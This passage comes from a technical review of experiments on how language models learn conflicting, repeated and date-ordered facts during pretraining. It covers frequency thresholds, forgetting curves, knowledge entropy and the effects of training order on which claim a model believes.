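| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Even the smallest model seems to prefer correct mathematics by the pairwise test, but only the largest does by the summed test. Small models put some probability on answers they have never seen, so their low shares in the summed test don't mean that they preferred errors. In a related test with no false solutions in the training text, a 3.5-million-parameter model gave the correct answer only 64.1% of the probability, against 99.7% for an 86-million-parameter one.

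A further experiment shows that the pairwise test can mislead. Krestnikov replaced the single false rule with two, chosen at random for each problem. The correct solution's pairwise win rate rose from 47% to 79%, but its share of the probability hardly changed, going from 47.9% to 47.8%. The first version of the paper presented the higher win rate as evidence that models prefer whichever system of answers is easier to compress, an argument Krestnikov has since withdrawn. This problem with the pairwise test affects Li and colleagues' results less, because each side of a conflict in their data had exactly one value.

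The difference between random and coherent errors remained in larger models. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution's share was 54.5% to 56.8% with random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% with coherent ones. Coherent errors had a similar effect in ordinary prose. Krestnikov swapped names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an even mixture of real and altered paragraphs favoured the real version in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

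The result seems to depend on whether the model can predict the error. In another test, the wrong answer was the right one plus an offset from a table of ten, and the last digit of one number in the problem determined which offset applied. A model can learn that pattern, and the correct answer's share fell to between 43% and 45% in the five larger models. The correct answer was still more probable than the specific wrong answer the pattern produced, with 65% of their combined probability in the 474-million-parameter model. Krestnikov warns that the fall might partly reflect lower confidence in the arithmetic. One consistent rule also did not fit the general picture. It corrupted only the first multiplication in a derivation, and the correct solution kept 55.6% against it at 86 million parameters. The reason is unclear.

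For the football club, this suggests that ten careless articles naming ten different wrong coaches would do little harm, because each name would get only a small part of the probability, whereas if all ten copied the same mistake, that wrong name would get nearly as much probability as the right one. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote their own solutions, those trained with random errors were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 35.5% for those trained with coherent errors.

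### How far repetition outweighs the rest

When an error is coherent, the correct answer has no advantage over it except any difference in frequency, so the more common answer tends to win. In Krestnikov's smallest model, the false system was ahead in 53% of pairs when the two were equally common, 72% when it made up 60% of the solutions, and 90% when it made up 80%. Under frequency matching, the majority answer would be ahead in every pair, but the model's probabilities varied from problem to problem, so it sometimes fell behind.

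Outnumbering the correct answer has much less effect when the errors differ from one another. Krestnikov gave each problem one correct solution and four different random errors. If the model simply matched frequencies, the correct solution's share would be 20%. With 86 million parameters, its share was 36%.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports an experiment that isolates the effect of frequency in existing models. The researchers trained the models further on 4,000 shuffled sentences about pairs of people, varying how often a keyword appeared with each person. When a keyword had appeared more often with the wrong person, the models favoured that person more. All nine runs shifted in this direction, but the average effect was ten times as large in Ministral, a small model from Mistral, as in Llama. The sentences contained competing associations rather than contradictory claims, so the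 experiment shows a simpler kind of frequency effect.

Repetition also has diminishing returns, especially against an established belief. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports training Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts. The model believed 8% of them after one document per fact, 28% after 100, and 32% after 500. The one-number model in the previous section also predicts that each further repetition adds less.

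*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) finds that models given conflicting statements in a prompt favour credible sources, but that repeating a statement from a less credible source can flip the choice. Fine-tuning results point the same way, since Li and colleagues reversed the preference for newspapers over novels by adding texts that agreed with the novels.

### When a rare claim is not learned at all

In the experiments so far, models gave a claim more probability the more often it was mentioned. But when a model must also learn from other web text, mentions may not raise a claim's probability until they reach a certain frequency. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed synthetic biographies into a large set of educational web pages. They trained Pythia models on the mixtures, mostly from scratch, and counted a detail as learned only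 if the model wrote it out exactly.

One experiment trained a 70-million-parameter model on 32 billion tokens, using a mixture that included 320,000 biographies. When biographies made up 10% to 25% of the text, the model learned almost none of them. Accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. For a 410-million-parameter model with four times as many biographies, accuracy stayed near zero up to a 30% share and reached 80% at a 40% share. Increasing the model's size while keeping the mixture fixed produced an equally sudden change.

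Longer training hardly helped. At a share of 20%, the researchers extended the smaller model's training to 512 billion tokens, by which time it had seen every biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy was still near zero. Only 25 exposures to each claim were enough to produce the preferences that Li and colleagues measured, but their model was a hundred times larger and was training on nothing else, and their test was much easier to pass. The number of mentions alone is therefore a poor guide to what a model will learn, because its size and what else it is learning also matter.

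Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack. Capacity is limited, and the best use of each unit is whatever lowers the loss most. A fact that appears rarely saves little loss, so general patterns in web text take the space first. As the model grows, the remaining patterns become less valuable, and at some point the fact is worth storing. If M is the model's capacity and the loss on web text falls as M to the power −α, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact should follow

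f_threshold ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

The exponent α + 1 was 1.283 when estimated from the loss on web pages and 1.152 when estimated from the measured thresholds. With an exponent of 1.152, a model ten times as large can learn facts about fourteen times as rare.

The same reasoning shows how a claim's frequency could determine whether a model stores it at all when it conflicts with another claim. Suppose that 90% of mentions name coach A and 10% name coach B, and that a model with no knowledge of the club would consider 1,000 names equally likely. Its loss on the name is then about 10 bits per mention. If it stores A's name and gives it 90% probability, the loss falls to 1.5 bits. If it stores B's name too, the loss falls to 0.5 bits. Each name takes about 10 bits of capacity, but storing A's reduces the loss by 8.5 bits per mention, while adding B's reduces it by only 1 more. If storing other text reduces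 the total loss by more per bit of capacity than storing B's name, but by less than storing A's, the most efficient model stores A's name alone. It then spreads the 10% that should go to B over the other 999 names, so B gets about 0.01%.

This is an extrapolation, because Gu and colleagues' biographies did not contradict one another. Models can keep both claims when each has enough support. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) continued the pretraining of four models on biographies of 1,000 people, with each person's biographies conflicting in one detail. The models became uncertain between the two values, while versions trained on only one biography per person were confident. Proportional answers should be most likely under these conditions, because the dataset was small and had no web text competing for space.

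Because of the threshold, a model can also learn more when a fixed amount of text covers fewer facts. Gu and colleagues found that a 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. When they kept only 56.25% of the biographies, so that each recurred more often, accuracy rose to about 40%, but when they kept 62.5%, it was nearly zero. The knapsack theory describes a model after sufficient training and does not take order into account, so it cannot predict whether a model would remember a claim that is too rare to be learned over a whole run if its few mentions came just before the end.

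## Experiments that insert a new fact early, midway or late in pretraining

A model can fail to believe a claim that nothing contradicts, either because it learned little from the claim or because it forgot the claim while training on other text. Both could depend on timing. A half-trained model might learn facts more easily than a nearly finished one, and a fact inserted early is followed by more training that could make the model forget it. To measure these effects, researchers resume a pretraining run from a checkpoint, insert invented facts at known steps and test the model as training continues. These experiments show how much the model gains from each exposure to a claim and how fast it loses that gain, but they cannot show which of two conflicting claims it would believe.

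### What one exposure does

Much of the later work builds on an experiment in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3, because its developers had released the exact order of the training data and the optimiser state along with the checkpoints. They resumed training models of 1 and 7 billion parameters at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, changing the original data only by inserting new facts.

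GPT-4 wrote 120 encyclopedia-style passages about things that don't exist, such as a government of Mars led by a prime minister called Zorgon. Forty passages appeared once in the training data, forty appeared ten times in identical wording, 100 steps apart, and forty appeared ten times in different paraphrases. The insertions stopped after 1,000 steps, and ordinary training continued for another 1,500.

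At every step, the researchers measured the log probability of the phrase that completed a test sentence. Some test sentences came straight from a passage, others reworded it, and the hardest combined information from several of its sentences. For example, one passage stated that Mars reformed its politics under Zorgon's leadership. The reworded test sentence described the same reform, and the model had to complete it with "Zorgon's leadership".

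The log probability rose soon after each exposure, then fell as training moved on to other text. The next exposure added to what remained of the previous gain, so the model learned the facts by accumulation. The first exposure had the largest effect, and later ones had roughly equal effects. Identical copies produced bigger jumps than paraphrases, but the model forgot them faster, and by step 2,000 the two groups had gained about the same amount.

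The jumps were larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one, but they did not grow between the early and late checkpoints. The larger model's learning rate fell from 0.00028 at the first checkpoint to 0.00010 at the last, which might have hidden an improvement. Chang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the same constant rate at all three checkpoints, using smaller batches to save computing time, and again found no improvement. So a new fact produces about the same initial jump whether it arrives after 170 billion tokens or 1.5 trillion. The experiment doesn't cover the very beginning of training, and the 1-billion-parameter model behaved erratically at its earliest checkpoint.

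### The forgetting curve and the minimum rate of repetition

To describe forgetting, the researchers calculated R, the share of the total gain that remained t steps after the peak that followed the last exposure. Plotted against the logarithm of t, R fell in nearly a straight line:

R(t) ≈ a × log₁₀(τ/t)

Here a is the share of the original gain that the model loses each time t grows tenfold, and τ is the point where the line reaches zero.

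In the test that most closely matches the football reports, the model saw paraphrases and then had to complete reworded sentences. For the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens, a was 0.23 and τ was about 87 billion tokens, or roughly 21,000 steps at about 4.2 million tokens per batch. By the formula, 53% of the gain remains after 100 steps, 30% after 1,000 and 7% after 10,000.

If a fact appears only once every 30,000 steps, the model loses the whole gain from each mention before the next, so the gains never add up, however long training continues. Chang and colleagues define the learnability threshold as the longest interval between mentions at which a model can still learn a fact. The full 7-billion-parameter run lasted 557,000 steps, so with a threshold of 21,000 steps, a fact would need about 27 evenly spaced mentions.

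That number is very uncertain. The researchers followed forgetting for only about 1,500 steps, so they estimated τ by extending the line roughly fourteen times further. The same test gave a τ of about 66,000 steps at the early checkpoint and 70,000 at the late one, which would reduce the requirement to eight or nine mentions. The line may also bend before it reaches zero. The researchers call the relationship a power law, but their formula is logarithmic. Under a true power law, the gain would keep shrinking without ever disappearing, so there would be no sharp threshold. The researchers also warn that the real threshold may differ from their estimate, and that conflicts between older and newer facts in the training text could change it.

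Frequent mentions are not always enough for a model to learn a fact. In the longest run by Gu and colleagues, each biography appeared about every 170 million tokens, some 500 times as often as a τ of 87 billion tokens would require, but the 70-million-parameter model still learned almost none of them. Model size also affected forgetting in OLMo. On the same test at the middle checkpoint, the 1-billion-parameter model's τ was about 5,200 steps, a quarter of the larger model's.

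With batches one-sixteenth the size, τ for the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 87 billion tokens to about 2.5 billion, but only from 21,000 steps to 9,400. Most of the difference in tokens therefore comes from smaller batches giving more updates for the same amount of text. The learning rate also matters. The model forgot identical copies more slowly at the late checkpoint, where a was 0.20 instead of 0.25, but this advantage disappeared when all the checkpoints used the same learning rate.

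The curve can also be used to estimate the recency effect that forgetting alone can produce. Suppose two facts start with equal gains, and the model last sees one 1,000 steps before the end of training and the other 10,000 steps before. By the fitted curve, it keeps four times as much of the gain for the more recent fact. If it last saw both hundreds of thousands of steps before the end, the curve predicts that no gain remains for either, so their order no longer matters.

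### Early and late insertions over a whole run

*Hubble* (2025) describes a more direct comparison, in which researchers inserted text during only one part of a pretraining run and tested the model's memory of it afterwards. Models trained on the text only early in the run remembered it less well than models trained on it late. In runs designed to track forgetting, recall of Wikipedia passages inserted early in training rose during the insertions, peaked after the last one and then declined, even though each passage had appeared 256 times.

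Facts that occur naturally in training text show a similar pattern. According to *LMEnt* (2025), models acquired the most facts in the last interval of training, although the learning rate was lowest then. The peak varied with the type of fact, coming earlier for facts about religion than for facts about country. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not choose when each fact appeared.

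*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports the opposite pattern for email addresses. Models were more likely to reproduce an address immediately after training on it if that happened near the start of training rather than later. The two studies' measures need not agree, because reproducing an address requires getting every character right, whereas Chang and colleagues could detect a small rise in probability. The email study also found that some forgotten addresses became extractable again after the model trained on text that shared word sequences with them, so a model can keep some trace of an answer it can no longer give.

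### Do models learn less late in pretraining?

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) pose a stronger challenge to the finding that timing hardly affects the initial gain. In *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, they propose that models become worse at learning new facts during pretraining because the models come to rely on a narrower part of their memory.

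By memory they mean the feed-forward layers, which make up a large part of the network. Each of these layers contains a set of memory vectors v₁, v₂, … For every token, the layer computes a coefficient for each vector and outputs the weighted sum c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … Knowledge entropy measures how evenly the model uses the vectors. The researchers averaged the absolute size of each coefficient over 2,000 pieces of training text and divided it by the layer's total, which gives each vector a share pᵢ. The entropy of a layer is

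H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

and the model's knowledge entropy is the sum over its layers. A layer with four equally active vectors would have an entropy of 1.39. If one vector had 97% of the activity and the others 1% each, it would be 0.17.

Knowledge entropy fell steadily during pretraining in both OLMo models, although the total drop in the smaller one was under 1%. This decline could affect learning because the gradient for each vector is proportional to its coefficient. If most of the activity is in a few vectors, training on new facts mainly changes those vectors, which already store older knowledge.

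To test this, Kim and colleagues trained each of four checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model on about 210 million tokens of biomedical abstracts, mixed with the invented passages from the earlier experiment. They measured acquisition as the percentage improvement in the log probability of the test phrases, and forgetting as the percentage drop in the average score on six benchmarks of science questions and common sense. The forgetting measure therefore reflects general ability more than memory for particular facts.

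| Checkpoint (steps) | Acquisition, rate 0.0001 | Acquisition, rate 0.0004 | Acquisition, rate 0.001 | Forgetting, rate 0.0001 | Forgetting, rate 0.0004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 21.6% | 25.2% | 17.3% | 2.4% | 10.5% |
| 369,000 | 23.0% | 24.8% | 15.7% | 3.2% | 12.9% |
| 554,000 | 23.7% | 21.4% | 10.7% | 4.6% | 17.0% |
| 738,000 | 22.6% | 18.8% | 5.0% | 7.3% | 19.5% |

In the main experiment, with a learning rate of 0.0004, the last checkpoint learned less than the first and forgot nearly twice as much. It did particularly badly on passages it saw only once, assigning their test phrases a lower probability after the extra training than before.

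The learning rate explains much of the disagreement with Chang and colleagues. At a rate of 0.0001, the last checkpoint learned slightly more than the first, though slightly less than the two in between. Chang and colleagues' late test started at almost that rate because they had kept OLMo's original schedule, and their constant-rate test used about 0.0002. Their last checkpoint was also only about two-thirds of the way through its run, while most of the decline in the table comes in the second half. They continued with the original training data, whereas Kim and colleagues switched to biomedical text. When Kim and colleagues used ordinary web pages instead, the difference in acquisition between early and late checkpoints shrank from 6.4 percentage points to 3.4.

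A late checkpoint can thus learn new facts about as well as an early one if the learning rate stays low, as it normally would at that point in pretraining. It learns them less well if someone raises the rate again for further training. But forgetting tripled between the first and last checkpoints even at a learning rate of 0.0001, though the last checkpoint also had higher benchmark scores to lose.

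The evidence that narrower memory use causes these changes is mixed. Knowledge entropy and acquisition correlated at 0.94 across checkpoints, but any quantity that changes steadily during pretraining would also correlate strongly with acquisition. Kim and colleagues therefore intervened by enlarging the weights that produce the less active half of the coefficients. The final checkpoint then learned more and forgot less, although it still did worse than a middle checkpoint with similar entropy. The same intervention made early and middle checkpoints perform worse after training. It also increased the size of the updates to the affected vectors, so the benefit may not come from more even use alone.

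### Before a model can store facts

None of these experiments covers the first steps of training. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) does, by training a small model (44 million parameters) from scratch on invented biographies. The standard dataset described 64,000 people with six details each, such as university and employer. Every biography was newly worded, and the test sentences used templates the model had never seen for that person.

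Learning had three phases. The model first learned general statistics, such as which universities exist. Its loss then plateaued at the level expected of a model that knows how common each answer is but nothing about any individual. It began to link people to their own details only after this plateau, whose length was almost proportional to the number of people in the dataset.

During the plateau, the model's attention layers were learning to connect each detail to the person's name. Until they could do this, an error in predicting someone's university changed the model in ways that were tied to many irrelevant words and only weakly to the name. Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by training a new model with attention patterns copied from a partly trained one. When the patterns were copied from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau and began learning individual facts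 much sooner.

The researchers infer that a model does not retain data it saw before the plateau ended. If so, the earliest claims in training are at a disadvantage, and the gain from an exposure varies over the run. They suspect that similar plateaus occur when models learn from ordinary text, but they did not test this.

The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others. In one set of experiments, the person ranked i appeared with a probability proportional to i^−α, and the plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the most common person appears about 126 times as often as the person ranked 1,000th. Frequent repetition of a few people helped the attention layers develop, but the model then learned the rare people more slowly. Too much imbalance made it overfit.

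A better schedule began with a subset of the people and switched to all of them later. With 128,000 people, the model recalled 94.9% of the details. A model trained for the whole run on only 83,000 people recalled 97.7% of their details, or 63% of the details for all 128,000. Order made a large difference here because the early repetition prepared the model to learn about people introduced later, so this isn't a primacy effect for claims.

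Adding new people after training was much more disruptive. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a finished model only on new biographies, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The model already gave confident wrong answers about people it had never seen, and had to correct these before it could learn the right ones. Mixing in old biographies helped the model recover but didn't prevent the initial drop.

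The attention patterns hardly changed during this collapse. A tiny network with no attention layers behaved similarly when it learned new pairs of names and details, which suggests that the damage is in the feed-forward memory. The novelty of the data seems to matter more than the additional training itself. Further training on people who had appeared only rarely in a model's earlier data raised its accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70% without a similar collapse.

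Zucchet and colleagues also divided the 64,000 people into groups and trained on one group after another. Each new group was easier to learn than the last, until the learning rate became too low. The models forgot faster than they learned, so they generally knew recent groups better. In the run with eight groups, however, the model ended up knowing the seventh better than the eighth, because the last steps were too small either to teach it much about the eighth or to erase the seventh. This fits with Bergsma and colleagues' finding that models best retained text from shortly before the end of pretraining. The biography experiments probably overstate how fast models forget, since the training data changed completely from one group to the next. Zucchet and colleagues suggest this is why their models forgot more than OLMo did.

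### Where early exposure does help

Early exposure can make later learning more durable, according to *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a 135-million-parameter model in three stages. They trained it first on about 10 billion tokens, mostly web text, then on up to 300 million tokens of specialised text, such as writing about music, and then fine-tuned it on 200 million tokens of something else, such as chemistry. They varied how much of the specialised text they also mixed into the first stage, and measured how much the model's loss on that text rose after fine-tuning.

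In one experiment, that share was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and the second stage continued until the loss on music stopped improving. The models then performed almost equally well on music. A difference became clear only after the chemistry training, when models pretrained on more music had lower music loss.

These models had also seen more music text in total. A second experiment removed that advantage by using each piece of music text exactly once, either in pretraining or in the second stage. Moving more of it into pretraining made the model worse at music immediately after the second stage but better after it had then been trained on chemistry, so early exposure helped it retain what it had learned. Part of this benefit may come from spacing, because the early music text was scattered among web pages while the later text came in one block.

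Most results held in models with 1 billion parameters. Early exposure did not noticeably improve the trade-off between retaining the instructions and learning the later task with one instruction dataset, FLAN, but it did with a more modern instruction mixture. Feng and colleagues also examined a released 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, comparing instruction examples that it predicted equally well after instruction tuning. After further training on chemistry, performance fell about a quarter as much on examples already familiar from pretraining as on unfamiliar ones. The researchers did not control this model's training data, so the familiar examples may differ in other ways.

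They explain the benefit with a two-layer linear network, in which each feature's strength is the product of one weight from each layer, w₁w₂. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. If both are zero, neither can change, so in this idealised model a feature whose weights are both zero after pretraining stays at zero through all later training.

Suppose music text has its own feature with strength β. A model pretrained without music never develops this feature. In the second stage, it can improve on music only by changing features it also uses for other text, and training on chemistry then changes those features again. If music makes up a fraction α of pretraining, its feature has an effective strength of αβ. When this exceeds the strength of the competing features, pretraining develops the music feature first, and the second stage can build on it. Chemistry text doesn't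 activate the music feature, so it produces no gradient there and leaves what the model learned about music intact.

The formal proof relies on two conditions that contradict each other. The first requires β to be less than half the amount by which the competing features differ between web text and music, while the second can hold only if β is greater than those features' full strength on music. The result seems to hold without the first condition if the second stage gets close enough to its optimum, but a linear network only illustrates what might happen in a language model.

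Other evidence of an early advantage also concerns skills. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), researchers trained models on abstract data before, during or after ordinary language pretraining, then fine-tuned them to answer questions. The abstract data helped most when it came first and less when partway through. When it came last, it gave no average improvement at any learning rate the researchers tried.

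These results show a primacy effect for skills and subject areas, but not for individual claims. Feng and colleagues measured loss over whole collections of text, and their explanation requires later training to leave the early features unchanged. That is unlikely to hold for conflicting claims. A report that names coach B mentions the same club and job as a report that names coach A, so it would probably activate the features that store A's name.

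## Experiments that present the same changing facts in date order or shuffled

In the previous section's experiments, nothing in the training text contradicted the inserted facts. A direct test of order needs conflicting claims and two training runs on the same text, one in date order and one shuffled. Zhao and Zhu ran this test with claims about invented people. Researchers at Kyutai, an AI laboratory in Paris, ran a looser version on eight years of web pages.

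### Invented people who change jobs

Zhao and Zhu generated 25,000 people for their smallest models and more for the larger ones. Each person has a birthday, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. Each person appears in 1,000 records dated between 2000 and 2024, and every record gives all six details as they stood at the time. Birthdays and birth cities never change, but a typical person changes university and field three times and employer ten times. Each of those employers therefore appears in about 90 of the person's records on average, and these conflict with the records that name other employers.

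Zhao and Zhu arranged the records in two ways. In date order, each person's records run from 2000 to 2024, with other people's records in between. In the shuffled version, the same records come in random order. For each arrangement they made one training set with the year at the start of every record ("In 2010, …"), one with no years, and one with years on a random half of the records. They trained models of 110, 350 and 682 million parameters on each of the six sets for five epochs. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) had already reported that attaching dates to training text improves recall of facts from the training period. With the six sets, Zhao and Zhu could check whether dates still help when the text arrives in date order.

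Throughout training, the researchers tested the models on people's details in 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2020, and on records from the batch just seen. The model trained in date order on records with years did well on 2005 while training was passing through that year, then lost those answers as training moved on. The same happened with each later year, and the cycle repeated when the next epoch started again at 2000. At the end of training, the model did well on people's latest details but poorly on earlier ones, even though every record included its year.

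The shuffled model did well on all four years. It reached this level during the first epoch, when it could already answer questions about batches it had not yet trained on. A job that lasts two years appears in about 80 records, so an unseen batch mostly repeats facts from earlier batches.

When training follows date order, later records contradict the records of an old employer, and nothing repeats them until the next epoch. In the smallest models' training, the last records from 2005 come about 7,000 steps before the end of an epoch, which is long enough for a fair amount of ordinary forgetting. The experiment therefore shows that order determines which answers the models retain, but not how much of the loss comes from contradiction and how much from lack of repetition.

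The setting also favours the latest claim more than ordinary pretraining does. Each person appears about once every nine steps, so the model has little time to forget a value between mentions. The learning rate fell only to a tenth of its peak over all five epochs, so it roughly halved during the last pass through the 25 years instead of decaying to zero.

### Why a date-ordered model has little use for dates

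Presenting the facts in date order changes how the model can lower its loss on the next stretch of training, though it doesn't change the total training loss.

Suppose that a football club has 1,000 records, of which the first 500 name coach A and the last 500 name coach B. Consider a stretch of training that contains 20 of these records, and let q be the share that name B. A model that ignores the year does best by giving B a probability of q. Its average loss on the name, in bits, is then

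H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

Using the year would bring this loss down to zero, so H(q) is the most that the year can save in that stretch.

When the records are shuffled, q stays close to one half, and knowing the year can save about 0.96 bits per record. In date order, 962 of the 981 possible stretches of 20 consecutive records name only one coach. In those stretches, q is 0 or 1, so H(q) is zero and knowing the year saves nothing. The other 19 span the change of coach and contain both names. Averaged over all 981, knowing the year can save 0.015 bits per record, less than a sixtieth of the saving in the shuffled run.

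The same reasoning works for any number of values. Let I stand for the person and the attribute, Y for the year and V for the value. The best loss without the year is the entropy H(V | I), the best loss with it is H(V | I, Y), and the difference is

H(V | I) − H(V | I, Y) = MI(V; Y | I)

which is the mutual information from the section on mathematics. For their smallest models, Zhao and Zhu measured at most 0.01 bits per record in date order and 0.69 bits when shuffled. They also counted how often consecutive records of the same person agree. The figure was about 99% in date order and about 20% after shuffling.

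A date-ordered model can therefore keep its loss low by linking each name to the last value it saw. When a person changes jobs, the model makes errors on a few records and then switches to the new employer. Its answers about 2005 become wrong, but training doesn't penalise this until the model sees 2005 records again. A shuffled model may see a person's 2005 employer and 2023 employer a few steps apart, and it can predict both only if it uses the year.

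The argument shows that a date-ordered model gains little from the year, but not whether it ignores the year. To test this, Zhao and Zhu took 115 dated questions whose historical answer differed from the 2024 answer and ran each with the historical year and with 2024. They then copied one internal activation at a time from the 2024 run into the historical run and measured how far the answer moved towards the 2024 answer. In the shuffled model, the year affected the answer strongly, starting in the first attention block. In the date-ordered model, its influence built up gradually over the layers and stayed much weaker. Date order thus produces a model that processes the year like any other word and gives it little weight.

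### How easily the latest claim gives way to another

A date-ordered model believes the latest claim, but the next claim can replace it fairly quickly. Zhao and Zhu tested this by training finished models on one new fact at a time, such as a new employer for a known person. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. They stopped each update once the new value was more probable than the old one. They also added facts about people who had never appeared in training.

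The table gives the median number of steps for some of their models.

| Parameters | Years in the records | Changing a fact: date order | Changing a fact: shuffled | Adding a person's fact: date order | Adding a person's fact: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million | None | 51 | 88 | 37 | 59 |
| 110 million | All | 53 | 73 | 37 | 52 |
| 682 million | None | 49 | 118 | 29 | 63.5 |
| 682 million | All | 54 | 87.5 | 31 | 54.5 |

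Across all model sizes and training sets, the date-ordered models needed 27% to 58% fewer steps than the shuffled models. Larger shuffled models were harder to change than smaller ones, but size made little difference for date-ordered models. In four separately trained pairs of the smallest model, trained without years, the reduction for details that change over time was between 44% and 52%, so it doesn't depend on a lucky initialisation. The reduction also persisted when the researchers updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, and when they changed the optimiser or the learning rate.

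To explain the difference, they derived a formula for the number of steps. Let D be the gap at the start, log p(old) − log p(new). An update has to close this gap, so the number of steps is D divided by the average amount that one step closes. The first step can be calculated in advance. Adam, the optimiser they used, begins by moving every weight by about the learning rate η in whichever direction lowers the loss. The loss on the new value then falls by about η times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient, written ‖g₀‖₁. As long as the old value has almost all of the probability that the two values share, and that shared total hardly changes, the gap closes by nearly the same amount. This gives

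number of steps ≈ D / (η × A × ‖g₀‖₁)

where A is a constant that allows for later steps being faster than the first. Zhao and Zhu set A to 1.27 using half of the updates to date-ordered models without years. With that one value, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the observed numbers of steps.

Most of the advantage comes from the gradient. When the researchers changed an existing fact, a date-ordered model's initial gap was 0.72 to 1.27 times its shuffled counterpart's, but its initial gradient was 1.4 to 2.8 times as large. The middle layers contributed most to it. The formula uses this gradient as an input, so it doesn't explain why date order produces a larger one.

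It also overstates the advantage in some cases. In the 110-million-parameter models with years, the date-ordered model had 1.03 times the gap and 2.02 times the gradient of the shuffled model, which implies about 49% fewer steps, but it actually needed 27% fewer. One reason is that A isn't constant. When fitted to each model separately, A ranged from 1.19 to 1.41 after date-ordered training and from 1.42 to 1.67 after shuffled training, because a shuffled model's gradient grows more during the update.

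Zhao and Zhu's measurements suggest that date-ordered training leaves a larger step size in the one-number model from the section on mathematics. If so, date-ordered training strengthens the recency effect, because the model switches to the next claim sooner than a model trained on shuffled facts would, and later switches again just as easily.

### Shuffled history with recent records in order

A model trained in date order retains little about the past, while one trained on shuffled records has no clear answer when a question doesn't name a year. Zhao and Zhu tried to avoid both problems with a mixed training set. They shuffled all records from before 2021 and kept their years. From 2021 onwards, they put each person's records in date order and removed the year from a random half. A comparison set contained the same records, all shuffled.

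Only the mixed set produced high accuracy on both dated questions about the past and undated questions about the present. The resulting model also needed 16% to 44% fewer steps than the fully shuffled one to learn a new value, and these updates accidentally changed 5% to 57% fewer facts about other people. The researchers also tried four published editing methods, which alter chosen weights directly. With all four, edits to the mixed model did at most about half as much damage to other people's facts.

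They repeated the experiment with 25,000 invented programming tools that each went through 25 versions, changing details such as the web address a program must call. They again shuffled the early versions and put the last four in order. When a question didn't name a version, the model trained on this data gave the latest value 98% of the time. A model trained on the same records, but with the last four versions shuffled as well, did so 26% of the time. When the question named a version, both models were almost always right.

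This is the cleanest evidence of a recency effect in these experiments. The two models saw the same sentences the same number of times, and both could give the old and the new values on request. The order of the sentences determined which value they gave when the question didn't specify a version.

Zhao and Zhu then tried the method on Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter Google model that had already been pretrained and instruction-tuned. They continued its training on 5,324 real facts that had changed between 2001 and 2023. For example, the dataset lists the head coach of the football club Tottenham Hotspur as Mauricio Pochettino for 2014–2019, José Mourinho for 2020 and Antonio Conte for 2021–2023. The training text combined undated questions covering 2016 to 2023, dated questions covering the whole period, and ordinary web pages. In the main version, the undated questions about each fact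 appeared in date order, with everything else shuffled in around them. In a comparison version, all of the text was shuffled.

With the ordered version, accuracy rose from 42% to 98% on undated questions and from 40% to 99% on questions about past years. Scores on three general benchmarks fell by at most 1.1 points. When the researchers later gave the models new answers to learn, the shuffled version needed 1.8 times as many steps as the ordered version, and the original Gemma needed 1.3 times as many.

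The rise from 42% to 98% reflects both order and practice, because the model was also trained on the tested facts in the test's question format. The same procedure on smaller models separates the two influences. A 110-million-parameter model that had trained on shuffled biographies began with 25% accuracy on undated questions. After further training on recent records, its accuracy was 93% when the records were in date order and 22% when they were shuffled. With the programming tools, accuracy reached 99% with ordered training and 76% with shuffled training. Order mattered in both cases, but its share of the improvement varied widely. The learning rate was constant throughout the extra training on biographies and in the Gemma test, so the last records had as much influence per step as the first.

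After the extra training, Gemma also lost about a quarter of the past-year answers it had originally got right on comparable changing facts that the researchers had left out of the training. This happened with both date order and shuffled order, so the extra training itself was the cause. Gemma's answers to an older set of factual questions, mostly about things that don't change, stayed as accurate as before.

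### Web pages in the order of their crawls

Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, used real web text, which is far less tidy than these records. At Kyutai, they trained 6-billion-parameter models on 2.5 trillion tokens each, drawn from Common Crawl pages in 24 European languages. The date-ordered run used five crawls a year from 2018 to 2025, one year after another, with about 315 billion tokens per year. The learning rate stayed level after a short warm-up. At the end of each year, they trained a copy of the model further while lowering its learning rate to a tenth of its value over 30,000 steps (a cooldown). This produced eight finished models with successive cutoffs. A second run used shuffled pages and produced finished models at the same token counts.

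To test the models, they built KairosQA, a set of 7,167 questions about facts that change. They started from 17 million entries in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. They kept only facts that had changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025 and were about the most-viewed fifth of the remaining subjects. Most of the questions are about sports teams, awards and public offices, and about 15% of the 2024 questions are about head coaches.

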